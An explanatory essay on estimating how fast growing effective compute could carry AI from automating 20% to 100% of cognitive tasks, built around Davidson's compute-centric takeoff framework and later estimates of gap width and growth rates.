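# Estimating how quickly growing effective compute takes AI from partial to full automation

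## What the calculation measures: effective compute and the two ends of the gap

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from handling a modest share of the mental work people are paid for to handling all of it. AI systems become more capable as more computation goes into training them, so one way to estimate the length of takeoff is to divide the extra computation needed to get from the partly capable system to the fully capable one by the rate at which available computation grows. Both quantities have to be estimated.

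Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, worked this idea up into a full model. Tom Davidson was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that now goes by the name Coefficient Giving, and the question was this: once AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, how long until it could automate 100%? (Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had used "takeoff" for a later stretch, from human-level AI to AI far beyond it, and the two meanings still get mixed up.)

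### Effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI system. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of a chip or data centre. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 blog post. Google's PaLM took about 2.5 × 10^24 two years later, 25 times as much.

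Compute appeals to forecasters partly because they can count it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, points out in *Grokking bioanchors* that "data" and "algorithms" have no standard units. It also notes that many of the methods behind modern AI are decades old and became competitive only when researchers got enough compute to run them at scale.

A raw count of FLOP doesn't capture how researchers keep getting more out of each operation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* illustrates this with a graph of capability against training compute. A better algorithm shifts the whole curve to the left, so a lab reaches the same capability with less compute. If a new method needs half as much compute, a lab that uses the same amount as before gets a system that would previously have needed twice as much. The efficiency gain is then 2, and effective compute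 is that gain multiplied by physical training compute.

A gain has to be a gain over something, and Davidson uses the algorithms of 2020 as the reference point. If algorithms in 2025 were ten times as efficient as in 2020, then a run of 10^26 physical FLOP in 2025 would count as 10^27 effective FLOP. Physical compute in turn depends on what chips cost and how much a developer spends, which gives three factors:

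effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Spending, FLOP per dollar and software all describe the largest training run of the day. "Software" here means only algorithmic efficiency. In an invented example, a developer spends $100 million at 10^18 FLOP per dollar, which buys 10^26 physical FLOP. If its software is ten times as efficient as that of 2020, the run uses 10^27 effective FLOP. If a year later the software is twice as efficient, a dollar buys 50% more physical compute, and the budget has doubled, effective compute has grown by a factor of 2 × 1.5 × 2 = 6.

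### Converting between units of growth

These calculations involve factors of thousands and millions, so forecasters count in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of 10, and 4 OOMs is a factor of 10,000. The number of OOMs in a factor is its base-10 logarithm, so doubling is 0.30 OOMs and growing by half is 0.18. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the growth rates of the three factors add when measured in OOMs. In the invented case, the sum is 0.30 + 0.18 + 0.30 = 0.78 OOMs, which is again a factor of 6.

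Published growth rates come in several forms. The base-10 logarithm of a "times per year" figure gives OOMs per year, and 0.30 divided by the OOMs per year gives the doubling time in years.

| Growth over a year | OOMs per year | Doubling time | Continuous rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 0.12 | 2.5 years | 28% |
| 2 times | 0.30 | 1 year | 69% |
| 3 times | 0.48 | 7.6 months | 110% |
| 10 times | 1.00 | 3.6 months | 230% |

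Astral Codex Ten quotes Epoch AI's estimates that each year physical compute in the largest runs grows 3.6-fold and algorithms become 3.0 times as efficient. Effective compute therefore grows by 0.56 plus 0.48 OOMs, or just over 1 OOM a year.

The continuous growth rates in the last column of the table are easy to misread. Economists often use these rates, which compound at every instant, because they add exactly. Davidson's longer *Takeoff speeds report* has an example in which spending grows at 30%, FLOP per dollar at 40% and software at 40%, for a total of 110%. Effective compute then multiplies by e^1.1, or about 3.0, each year, rather than by 2.1 as the total might suggest. At that pace, 0.48 OOMs a year, a distance of 6 OOMs takes about 13 years. At 2.1 times a year, it would take almost 19. When combining figures from different sources, it is best to convert each one into OOMs per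 year before adding.

### The two ends of the gap

The far end of the gap is AI that can perform essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, which Davidson calls AGI (artificial general intelligence). It could be a single system or a collection of specialised ones. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does. This includes parts of manual jobs, such as a plumber looking at a leak, working out the cause and deciding what to do next. Only the physical work is excluded.

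The near end is AI that can perform 20% of these tasks. The *Takeoff speeds report* weights each task by how much people earned doing it in 2020, because a plain count would depend on how finely the tasks are divided. An accountant paid $40 an hour who spends ten hours a week reconciling invoices adds $400 a week to that task's weight. A task's share is the total people earned doing it, divided by everyone's earnings from all cognitive tasks.

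World output is about $100 trillion a year and about half of it goes to labour, so AI that could take over 20% of the work could add roughly $10 trillion a year. Davidson thinks this estimate is a little high because many tasks have a physical component, though AI would probably also produce more than the people it replaced.

Davidson admits that the measure has weaknesses. People will invent new tasks that the 2020 weights leave out. Nobody can directly measure what percentage of tasks AI can perform, so a forecaster cannot be sure when AI passed the 20% mark.

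AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations would profit from doing the engineering and rearranging their work so that it performs the task, and could finish within a year if they made it a priority. A system that could handle insurance claims after six months of work on the insurer's records qualifies, even if no insurer ever does that work, but one that would need five years of rebuilding does not. The start and end points therefore depend on what AI could do with modest effort, which may be far more than firms have actually handed over to it.

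### Performing a task and automating it

An AI system that can do a job replaces everyone who holds that job only if there are enough copies of it. The *Takeoff speeds report* therefore distinguishes the share of tasks AI can *perform* from the share it can *automate*. Suppose people write a billion emails a day. AI can perform the task once a system writes emails as well as they do, but it can automate the task only when the available chips can run enough copies to write more than a billion comparable emails a day.

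This extra condition is mild in most scenarios, because training a system takes so much more compute than running it. Astral Codex Ten quotes an example from Davidson in which a developer trains AGI with 10^32 effective FLOP over four months. Four months is about 10^7 seconds, so the chips deliver about 10^25 effective FLOP per second. If a tenth of them run the finished system, and each copy needs 10^16 FLOP per second, the developer has about 100 million copies. The condition is harder to meet if AGI takes much less compute to train. With 10^28 effective FLOP, the same steps give only about 10,000 copies.

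Davidson defines the gap by what AI can perform, but measures the headline crossing time by what AI can automate. The two are close enough to treat as the same in a rough calculation, unless training requirements are very low.

### Why 20%

Davidson calls the choice of starting point "fairly arbitrary". AI might reach a 5% threshold through one isolated success, such as self-driving vehicles, without being much use elsewhere. By 50%, AI might already be transforming the economy, so the measurement would miss part of the period of interest. Starting at 15% or 30% would work about as well, but it would change the estimated crossing time, because a later start leaves less of the gap to cross. Two forecasters may therefore give different crossing times simply because they chose different starting points.

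Measuring takeoff by economic growth would avoid task percentages, for instance by timing how long annual growth takes to rise from 5% to 30%. Davidson did not use this as the main measure because AI's abilities could advance quickly while regulation or a shortage of physical equipment limited its effect on output.

### Where the method came from

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces the idea of forecasting AI by counting computation to Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who compared how many operations per second computers and the human brain perform. In 1988 Moravec used this comparison to predict human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040.

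*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) instead estimated how much compute it would take to *train* such a system. (TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.) Cotra used several biological quantities as rough guides. According to Epoch AI's summary, the lowest was the computation one brain performs from birth to age 32, with a median estimate of about 10^28 FLOP. The highest was all the computation nervous systems have performed during evolution, about 10^41 FLOP. Cotra combined the guides into a weighted distribution for the compute needed with 2020 algorithms, then projected better algorithms, cheaper chips and bigger budgets to estimate when developers could afford it. The median date was about 2050.

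Davidson added a second mark to the scale, for AI that can do a fifth of the work. He also let AI past this mark speed up the research that leads to the next system. The acknowledgements credit the researcher Carl Shulman with introducing many of the core ideas.

The framework has held up better than its inputs. Astral Codex Ten judges that most of Cotra's premises were right but that the forecast date was about twenty years too late, chiefly because algorithms improved by a factor of about 3 a year, while Cotra and Davidson had both assumed about 1.3.

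### The assumption and the rule

The calculation depends on the assumption that a system trained with more effective compute can perform more tasks. In Davidson's central scenario, AI trained with 10^32 effective FLOP can perform 20% of cognitive tasks and AI trained with 10^36 can perform all of them, with the share rising steadily in between. Davidson illustrates this rise with Moravec's image of a slowly flooding landscape, where the water covers the low ground of arithmetic and chess first and the high ground of science and art last.

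The assumption could fail if someone found an approach so different that its compute couldn't meaningfully be compared with that of older systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of such forecasts, raised this objection to Cotra's method. Astral Codex Ten found in February 2026 that no such break had yet occurred. Davidson put the chance of a large, sudden jump in ability around the human level at about 6%. He also conceded that the model leaves out data, and a shortage of data could slow progress even where compute is plentiful.

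Given the assumption, the time needed to cross the gap is its size in OOMs of effective compute divided by growth in OOMs per year. Davidson's best guess for the gap is 4 OOMs, within a range of roughly 1 to 8. With baseline growth of 1 OOM a year, meaning growth with no help from AI in research, crossing a 4 OOM gap takes four years.

Those four years assume a constant speed, and the claim to be tested is that the speed increases along the way. AI that can do a fifth of all cognitive work can presumably do a good part of AI research too, which would make effective compute grow faster and bring more capable AI sooner. On this view, a gap that takes years to cross at constant speed might close in months. The time saved depends heavily on when the acceleration arrives. If the speed doubled with every OOM crossed, the four OOMs would take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and 6 weeks, a little under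 two years in all. If the first OOM takes a year, the whole crossing takes at least that long, however fast the later stages go. Crossing the gap in months therefore requires research to be running well above its baseline speed near the start.

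## Set the width of the gap

Nobody has built an AI system capable of full automation, so forecasters have to infer the width of the gap from indirect evidence. In 2023, Davidson combined several weak lines of evidence that pointed to quite different widths.

### Davidson's evidence

The total training requirement for AGI limits how wide the gap can be. Davidson's median guess was 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The largest training run at the time, PaLM's, had used about 3 × 10^24, and PaLM clearly couldn't do a fifth of all cognitive work, so the gap could be at most 11.5 OOMs. (The summary gives 7.5, apparently a slip, since the *Takeoff speeds report* has 12.) Davidson then guessed that even a run 300 times larger, at 10^27, would fall short of the 20% mark, which lowers the limit to 9 OOMs. A lower estimate of the compute AGI needs would lower the limit by the same number of OOMs.

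Past scale-ups show how much capability a given number of OOMs adds. GPT-3 had roughly 300 times the effective compute of GPT-2, or 2.5 OOMs. Davidson compared the two and guessed that AI able to do 20% of language tasks would need about two more jumps of that size, or 5 OOMs, to do them all. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* applies the same reasoning to GPT-3 and GPT-4, which are about 2 OOMs apart. The improvement between them looks smaller than the step from doing a fifth of human jobs to doing all of them, so the gap is probably wider than 2 OOMs.

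Benchmark scores led to a similar estimate. The researcher Lukas Finnveden had extrapolated the GPT models' scores on a set of tests and projected that they would pass 90% on the first test about 4 to 5 OOMs before the last. Davidson cut this to 3 because developers had since found a more efficient way to divide compute between bigger models and more data, then added 2 because real jobs vary far more than language tests do.

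Brain size points to a narrower gap. Davidson infers from studies of brain volume and IQ that a 10% larger brain adds about 4.5 IQ points. A brain ten times as large, which takes about 24 successive 10% increases, would add about 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. An AI model ten times as large needs about 100 times the training compute, because it also needs about ten times the data, so the gap would be 2 OOMs. The gap would be only 1 OOM if the larger model could learn from the same amount of data, as people with larger brains do.

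The effort of automating part of a job also makes the gap smaller. Davidson imagines 100 small tasks, with each job using 90 of them, and supposes that partly automating a job is worthwhile only when AI can do 80 of its 90 tasks. If AI masters the tasks in random order, people keep nearly all the work until AI can do almost 90% of the tasks. Then most jobs become partly automatable, and soon afterwards fully automatable. The 20% mark would therefore come shortly before full automation.

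Long-horizon training, however, is a reason to make the gap wider. The horizon is how long a model has to work before its trainers can tell whether a change to it helped. That might be ten seconds for answering questions and a month for running a project, a difference of about 5 OOMs. If short-horizon training is enough for the first fifth of tasks and the rest need long horizons, the gap is wider than 5 OOMs.

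The *Takeoff speeds report* gives each line a weight from 1 to 5:

| Evidence | Width it suggests, in OOMs | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Total training requirement for AGI | a ceiling | 5 |
| Limits of AI in 2022 | lowers the ceiling to about 9 | 3 |
| Differences between kinds of task | about 5, perhaps 8 | 4 |
| Gains from scale within one kind of task | about 5 | 3 |
| Brain size across animals | about 3 | 2 |
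| Brain size among people | 2 to 3 | 3 |
| Trouble of automating half a job | smaller | 4 |
| Long-horizon training | above 5 | 2 |

Davidson's overall best guess was 4 OOMs, with anything from 1 to 8 plausible. The guess also depends on how much compute AGI needs. If AGI needs only 10^30 FLOP, the ceiling on the gap lowers the best guess to 2 or 3. If it needs 10^38 or more, long horizons become more likely and the guess rises to 5 or 6.

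### Lower bounds and averages

In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an unnamed reviewer objects to how Davidson combined these numbers and rates the problem as severe. The gap runs from the easiest useful task *for AI* to the hardest, so progress within a single kind of task is weak evidence of its width. For example, Davidson calculated that 1 to 3 OOMs of training compute would take an AI Go player from intermediate amateur to best in the world. But AI crossed the whole human range in Go when it had hardly started on other kinds of work.

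Brain size has a related weakness. A pocket calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 can't do mentally. AI gets some abilities very early and others very late, so it probably takes longer to cover the full range of tasks than a comparison along one human scale implies. The reviewer therefore treats the brain figures as lower bounds, possibly very loose ones. If one lower bound on the gap is 2 and another is 5, the gap is at least 5, and averaging them to 3.5 is a mistake.

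The objection is partly right. Without the brain figures, the differences between tasks would suggest a gap of about 5 OOMs or more. But the difficulty of automating half a job is still a reason to choose a smaller gap, and that difficulty isn't a lower bound. Four OOMs is a defensible compromise, though the true figure is more likely to be above it than below.

### What has aged since 2023

Davidson's ceiling on the gap needs updating to reflect larger training runs. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation would affect the world economy, puts the largest training run at the start of 2025 at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, counted with the algorithms of that date. If algorithms had become three times as efficient each year since 2020, that run is worth about 10^28 FLOP in Davidson's units, well above the 10^27 he used to set the ceiling. If AI at the start of 2025 could not yet readily do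 a fifth of cognitive work, and AGI still takes 10^36 FLOP, the gap can be at most 8 OOMs.

The brain-size estimate has held up less well. It implies a gain of 110 IQ points from 2 OOMs, or 3.7 standard deviations (of 15 points each) per OOM. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, compares this kind of estimate with AI's results on human exams. GPT-4 scored about 1 standard deviation above GPT-3.5 with perhaps 1 to 1.5 OOMs more effective compute. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 used ten times the compute of o1 and did about 1 standard deviation better in programming and mathematics contests. Redwood Research estimates about 1.2 standard deviations per OOM, with very wide error bars. At that rate, the same 110 points would take about 6 OOMs instead of 2.

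Davidson's guess of 10^36 rests on Cotra's comparisons with the brain. In the AI Futures Project's view, there is now better evidence. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) extrapolates the length of coding task that AI can complete, as measured by the research organisation METR, to the level where AI could replace a developer's whole coding staff. This gives an estimate of the effective compute such a system needs without any assumption about brains, but the estimate depends on whether the trend continues and on how long a task the system would have to handle.

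### Widths in later models

Epoch AI's *GATE* uses Davidson's concept of the gap but starts it earlier, when the automated share of work begins to rise above its small present value. The share then rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute until it reaches 100%. The default gap is 0.52 of the distance from the largest training run of early 2025 to full automation. That distance is about 9.1 OOMs, so the default gap is about 4.7 OOMs, and the suggested range of 0.4 to 0.8 is roughly 3.6 to 7.3 OOMs.

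These figures can't be used directly in a calculation that starts at 20%. If the share starts near zero and rises in a straight line, automating the first fifth of tasks takes about 0.9 OOMs, which leaves 3.8 OOMs between 20% and 100%. That is almost Davidson's number, but the agreement adds little evidence because Epoch AI built on Davidson's work.

Thomas Kwa uses a differently shaped curve in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published in February 2026. It covers only the tasks of AI research and development:

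share automated = 1 / (1 + (E_half / E)^v)

Here E is the effective compute of the best AI system, E_half is the level at which AI automates half the tasks, and v sets how steeply the automated share rises. The curve is easiest to use in terms of the odds, the automated share divided by the remaining share. Each tenfold increase in the odds takes 1/v OOMs of effective compute. Kwa puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2 and calls the inputs educated guesses.

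The odds are 0.25 at a 20% share and 99 at a 99% share, a 396-fold increase, or 2.6 factors of ten. If each tenfold rise in the odds takes 1.5 to 4.2 OOMs of effective compute, the gap is between 2.6 × 1.5 = 3.9 OOMs and 2.6 × 4.2 = 10.9 OOMs. Most of this range lies above Davidson's best guess, although the range covers a much narrower set of tasks. It is higher mainly because of the curve's long tail, where each further gain in the share takes more compute than the last.

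The AI Futures Project uses a series of milestones instead of a 20% mark. An Automated Coder can do all of an AI project's coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher can also match the best human at choosing research directions, and later milestones extend to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses the gap from Automated Coder to the AI that outperforms top experts, which the AI Futures Project expects to take 1.5 years to cross at full speed. In Gan's scenario, physical compute grows 8-fold over that time, or 0.9 OOMs. That is far too small for the width of the gap, because better algorithms also increase effective compute, and in most of the AI Futures Project's simulations they account for more than half of the progress.

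### Which tasks, and how many of them

Counting only AI research tasks changes both ends of the gap. Davidson assumes that AI research is somewhat easier to automate than other work, so AI might do 40% of research tasks by the time it does 20% of all tasks. The reviewer's reasons for this are that AI can check much of its own code automatically, benchmarks make progress visible, the work involves little physical labour, and AI companies have a strong incentive to rearrange their own work around AI. But research also needs deep understanding and creativity, which AI may acquire late.

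A forecaster may need to estimate both the share of tasks automated across the economy and the share automated in research. The economy-wide share defines the two ends of Davidson's gap, while the research share determines how much AI helps to cross it. If research is automated early, AI speeds up progress near the start of the gap, where doing so saves the most time.

Whether the gap ends at 99% or 100% can matter very little or a great deal, depending on the curve. The forum post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* explains that Davidson interpolates between the 20% and 100% marks. If 4 OOMs are spread evenly over those 80 percentage points, each point takes 0.05 OOMs, so stopping at 99% shortens the gap by only that much. On Kwa's curve, the share never reaches 100%, so the forecast stops at 99%. Going on to 99.9% would multiply the odds by ten again and add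 another 1.5 to 4.2 OOMs.

The AI Futures Project lets its coding curve level off at 105% so that it reaches 100% at a finite amount of compute. It does so where an ordinary curve of the same steepness would be at about 95%. With Kwa's steepness, going from there to 99% takes another 1 to 3 OOMs. A small adjustment to the top of the curve, which Kwa calls somewhat arbitrary, can therefore change the width of the gap by as much as Davidson's lines of evidence disagree.

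### The remaining gap

The full width applies only if AI stands at the 20% mark when the clock starts. If it has already passed the mark, only the remainder counts. With Davidson's 4 OOMs spread evenly, the remainder is

remaining gap = 4 × (100 − share AI can perform now) / 80

AI that can readily perform 40% of cognitive tasks is 3 OOMs of effective compute away from full automation, and AI that can readily perform 60% is 2 OOMs away. If AI is still below 20%, the time it takes to reach 20% matters for forecasting dates but is not part of the crossing time.

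Kwa's curve gives the remaining gap for AI research in the same way. Kwa estimates that AI had automated between 25% and 50% of research tasks in January 2026. The distance from there to 99% is between 3 OOMs (starting at 50%, with the steepest curve) and 10.4 OOMs (starting at 25%, with the flattest). Knowing the starting point more precisely would narrow this range only slightly, because most of the spread comes from the steepness of the curve.

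### A width that contradicts what AI can already do

A forecaster who chooses the compute needed for AGI and the width of the gap separately can easily pick values that can't both be right. If AGI takes 10^30 FLOP to train and the gap is 8 OOMs, AI trained with 10^22 FLOP would do a fifth of all cognitive work. GPT-3 was trained with well over ten times that much and could do far less than a fifth.

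Davidson guarded against this in the simulations by discarding combinations of inputs which implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research, which lowered the median gap to 3.3 OOMs. Those limits described AI in 2023, and reusing them now would exclude every combination that agrees with Kwa's estimate for January 2026.

That estimate is also hard to reconcile with Davidson's central case. By January 2026, a year after the run of about 10^28, the largest run would have been worth roughly 10^29 effective FLOP. In the central case, AI does 20% of all tasks, and perhaps 40% of research tasks, at 10^32. If Kwa is about right, AI reached that level of research automation nearly 3 OOMs earlier than in the central case.

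One fix is to keep AGI at 10^36 and widen the gap to about 7 OOMs. With the far end fixed, a wider gap can bring full automation sooner, because useful AI arrives earlier. Another fix is to keep the gap at 4 OOMs and move AGI down to about 10^33. Or AI research may be easier to automate than Davidson assumed, in which case neither end has to move. Current evidence doesn't settle which of the three is right. The worked case keeps the gap at 4 OOMs, because the rule for crossing time depends only on the gap's width, not on the position of the far end.

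### Endpoints that change halfway

Another common error is to estimate the width for one pair of endpoints and use it with another. Suppose a forecaster takes Davidson's 4 OOMs, reads that AI now does 40% of AI research tasks, and subtracts 1 OOM for progress already made. But 40% of research tasks may correspond to only 20% of all tasks, which is where Davidson's gap starts, and in that case all 4 OOMs remain. At a baseline of 1 OOM a year, the error makes the estimate a year too short. If the forecaster also ends the gap at 99% of research tasks, the upper endpoint differs from Davidson's too.

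Mismatched units can also distort the gap. Epoch AI's *GATE* measures effective compute relative to 2025 algorithms, while Davidson measures it relative to 2020 algorithms. Subtracting *GATE*'s present level from Davidson's AGI requirement without converting the units adds about 2.4 OOMs to the remaining gap.

The same care applies to thinking time, because AI often does better when it runs longer on a problem. In an example from *GATE*, running a system with 100 times the compute improves it as much as training it with 10 times the compute. A forecaster who counts that extra OOM for today's AI must also allow for it in the requirement for AGI, or leave it out of both.

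## Add up baseline growth and find the crossing time at constant speed

The other input to the calculation is baseline growth, the rate at which effective compute in the largest training run rises without help from AI. Davidson imagines a world in which developers keep building better AI but use it only for demonstrations, so it never speeds up anyone's work.

Effective compute is software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent, and it helps to split the dollars further:

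dollars spent on the largest run = world spending on AI chips × share that goes to the largest run

World spending can keep rising as long as investors are willing to pay, but the share can't go above 100%, so its growth must eventually stop.

### Algorithms

In 2023, most measurements showed algorithms doubling in efficiency every one to two years. Davidson followed Cotra in assuming slower progress for algorithms that could train AGI, with a doubling every 2.5 years. Davidson then added the effect of rising budgets, expecting actors to "wake up" to AI's economic potential when it could readily automate about 6% of tasks, and cumulative spending on software research to grow at about 25% a year after that. Each doubling of this spending had produced about 1.25 doublings of efficiency, so software would grow at 25 × 1.25 = 31% a year, or 0.13 OOMs.

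Later estimates are higher, but they range from 1.6 to 60 times a year, partly because they measure different things. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* counts only better algorithms, with training data and model size held fixed. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* compares 231 models to find how quickly the training compute needed for a given performance falls. *The Price of Progress* (2025) starts from how quickly the price of running models of a given ability falls, then removes the part due to cheaper hardware. The highest estimate, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, is based on the least compute anyone had used to reach each level of ability.

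| Estimate | Times a year | OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach: algorithms alone | 1.6 | 0.20 |
| Epoch AI: compute for a given performance | 2.8 | 0.45 |
| *The Price of Progress*: running costs | 3 | 0.48 |
| Epoch AI: best guess for all training | 10 (2 to 50) | 1.0 (0.3 to 1.7) |
| MIRI: catching up | 60 | 1.76 |

MIRI's figure is the wrong one for this calculation because it includes gains from distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on the output of a strong one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT with about 3% of the training compute. Distillation lets other developers catch up with the leader using less compute, but the leader gains nothing from it. Gundlach's figure is probably too low because it leaves out better training data, which Epoch AI thinks accounts for much of the gain.

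The two estimates near 3 agree less than they seem to, because one is about training models and the other about running them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists them beside a guess of about 4 times a year from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Epoch AI's guess of 10 times a year is meant to include reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. Developers publish so little about the compute they use for this stage that nobody can fit a reliable trend. Anson Ho, who made Epoch AI's guess, says it might be different on another day.

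About 3 times a year, or 0.5 OOMs, is a cautious choice. It is well inside Ho's interval and below the middle of it.

Software growth also depends partly on compute growth. In one experiment described by Epoch AI, a Transformer (the design behind today's language models) needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design, the LSTM, in runs of 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less in runs of 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Improvements like this help more in bigger runs, so software progress would probably slow if training runs stopped growing. A forecaster who cuts compute growth to almost nothing should therefore lower software growth too.

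### FLOP per dollar

Davidson estimated from past data that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research brings about 5 doublings of FLOP per dollar. Cumulative spending was growing at about 5% a year, which gives 25% annual growth in FLOP per dollar, a doubling roughly every three years or 0.10 OOMs a year. Davidson expected annual research budgets to grow at 17% after the wake-up. FLOP per dollar would double in less than a year if cumulative spending also grew at 17%, but cumulative spending responds slowly to larger annual budgets, and its growth rate would take about eight years to pass 10%. FLOP per dollar therefore grows slowly at first in this forecast and speeds up later.

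The measured rate is already higher. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, or 0.17 OOMs a year. It barely grew until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A forecaster who measured a single year could have found almost no growth or a doubling, so the rate should be measured over at least one full generation of chips.

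Labs that rent their chips also depend on rental prices, which rise during shortages. Rental prices had been falling by about 30% a year, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, but they rose 30% in four months in early 2026. That rise cuts the compute a dollar buys by 23%, or 0.11 OOMs, which is about eight months of hardware progress at Epoch AI's rate.

### World spending on AI chips

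Davidson guessed that world spending on compute would double every three years, which adds another 0.10 OOMs a year. He based this on recent growth in chip sales, the time it takes to build a chip factory, and how fast countries expanded munitions production in wartime.

Spending has grown much faster than that. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024, or 0.40 OOMs a year. Subtracting the 0.17 OOMs that come from better FLOP per dollar leaves 0.23 OOMs a year for spending, or about 70% growth.

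Capital spending by the hyperscalers, the big cloud companies that build most of the data centres, also supports this. It has been growing by about 70% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

### The share that goes to the largest run

Davidson thought in 2023 that the largest run's share of the world's chips could still grow by 3 to 4 OOMs, and that by 2030 the room would be down to 1 or 2. After the wake-up the share would triple each year until it reached a cap of around 10%. (Davidson also gives this growth as 72%, which compounds to only about 2 times a year. A tripling adds 0.48 OOMs a year and the lower rate adds 0.31.)

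Nobody directly measures the largest training run's share of compute, but we can infer its growth from other figures. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, or 0.70 OOMs a year. Chip sales account for 0.40 of that, so the remaining 0.30 must come from the largest run's share doubling every year. This is a rough figure because the periods don't match exactly.

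About half of that growth comes from longer runs. A run that lasts twice as long uses twice as much of the year's chip time. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that frontier runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, or 0.15 OOMs, and would last a full year by about 2029. Developers are unlikely to train for much longer than a year.

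Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It also estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 16 million Nvidia H100s were in operation at the end of 2025. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at its peak. At that rate, the world's AI chips would perform about 5 × 10^29 FLOP in a year, and Grok 4's training used about a thousandth of that. If the cap is 10%, the largest run's share can still grow by roughly 2 OOMs.

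The actual room is smaller because chips run well below their peak speed in practice, so Grok 4 used more chip time than the calculation implies. A lab also needs chips for research and for serving its users, and OpenAI had only about 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute for training, research and serving combined. One OOM of remaining room seems a fair guess, perhaps 1.5.

The growth rate of the largest run may be out of date. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, as the Chinese outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). These included models that pushed the frontier. If the largest run had grown 5 times a year from PaLM's 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 2022, it would have reached about 1.6 × 10^27 by 2026, more than ten times the 10^26 figure. Anthropic may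 still have done a few much larger runs, and so may other labs. But if frontier models are improving without much more physical compute, software must be adding more to the growth than the 0.5 OOMs chosen above.

### The total

| Component | Assumed in 2023, OOMs a year | Measured by 2026, OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| FLOP per dollar | 0.10, rising later | 0.17 |
| World spending on AI chips | 0.10 | 0.23 |
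| Share in the largest run | 0.31 to 0.48, then 0 | 0.30, then 0 |
| Total while the share rises | about 0.7 | about 1.2 |
| Total after the share stops rising | about 0.4 | about 0.9 |

The totals in the middle column are Davidson's own. The last total is a little higher than the sum of its parts because hardware progress speeds up over the years.

Davidson's 4 OOM gap would take about 8 years to cross at the 2023 rates. Developers can cross 1 OOM by raising the share, which adds no time because it happens while the other components grow. Those components have to supply the other 3 OOMs at 0.4 OOMs per year, which takes 3 / 0.4 = 7.5 years. Davidson's full simulation, which models investment in more detail and includes extra bottlenecks, takes about 12 years to cross the same gap without help from AI.

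A later re-run of that simulation with growth rates from Epoch AI had effective compute growing about 12-fold a year (1.08 OOMs), compared with about 2.5-fold (0.40 OOMs) in the original. Most of the increase comes from replacing cautious assumptions about algorithms and training budgets with measurements.

At the 2026 rates, a 4 OOM gap takes 3.4 years to cross. The share grows by about 1 OOM in that time, which is probably as much as it can grow. If it couldn't grow at all, the crossing would take 4.5 years. Software is a much larger source of uncertainty. Epoch AI's interval for software growth is 2 to 50 times a year. With another 0.70 OOMs a year from compute, the same gap takes 4 years at the low end of that interval and 20 months at the high end.

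### One-off gains and narrow gaps

Raising the share helps most when the gap is narrow. If the share has time to reach its cap during the crossing, the rule is

crossing time = (gap − one-off gain) / growth that continues

With Davidson's numbers, a gap of 4 OOMs takes (4 − 1) / 0.4 = 7.5 years and a gap of 2 OOMs takes (2 − 1) / 0.4 = 2.5 years, so halving the gap cuts the time by two thirds. The rule doesn't work for very narrow gaps, because it gives a time of zero for 1 OOM, but the share needs a few years to rise that far. For these gaps the total rate applies, and 1 OOM at 0.7 OOMs a year takes about 17 months.

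How much the share can still grow at the start of the gap also depends on how much compute AGI takes. If AGI takes relatively little, developers will reach the 20% mark while the largest run still uses a tiny part of the world's chips. They can then cross much of the gap by giving one run more chips. If AGI takes a great deal, they will probably have raised the share as far as it can go before they reach the gap.

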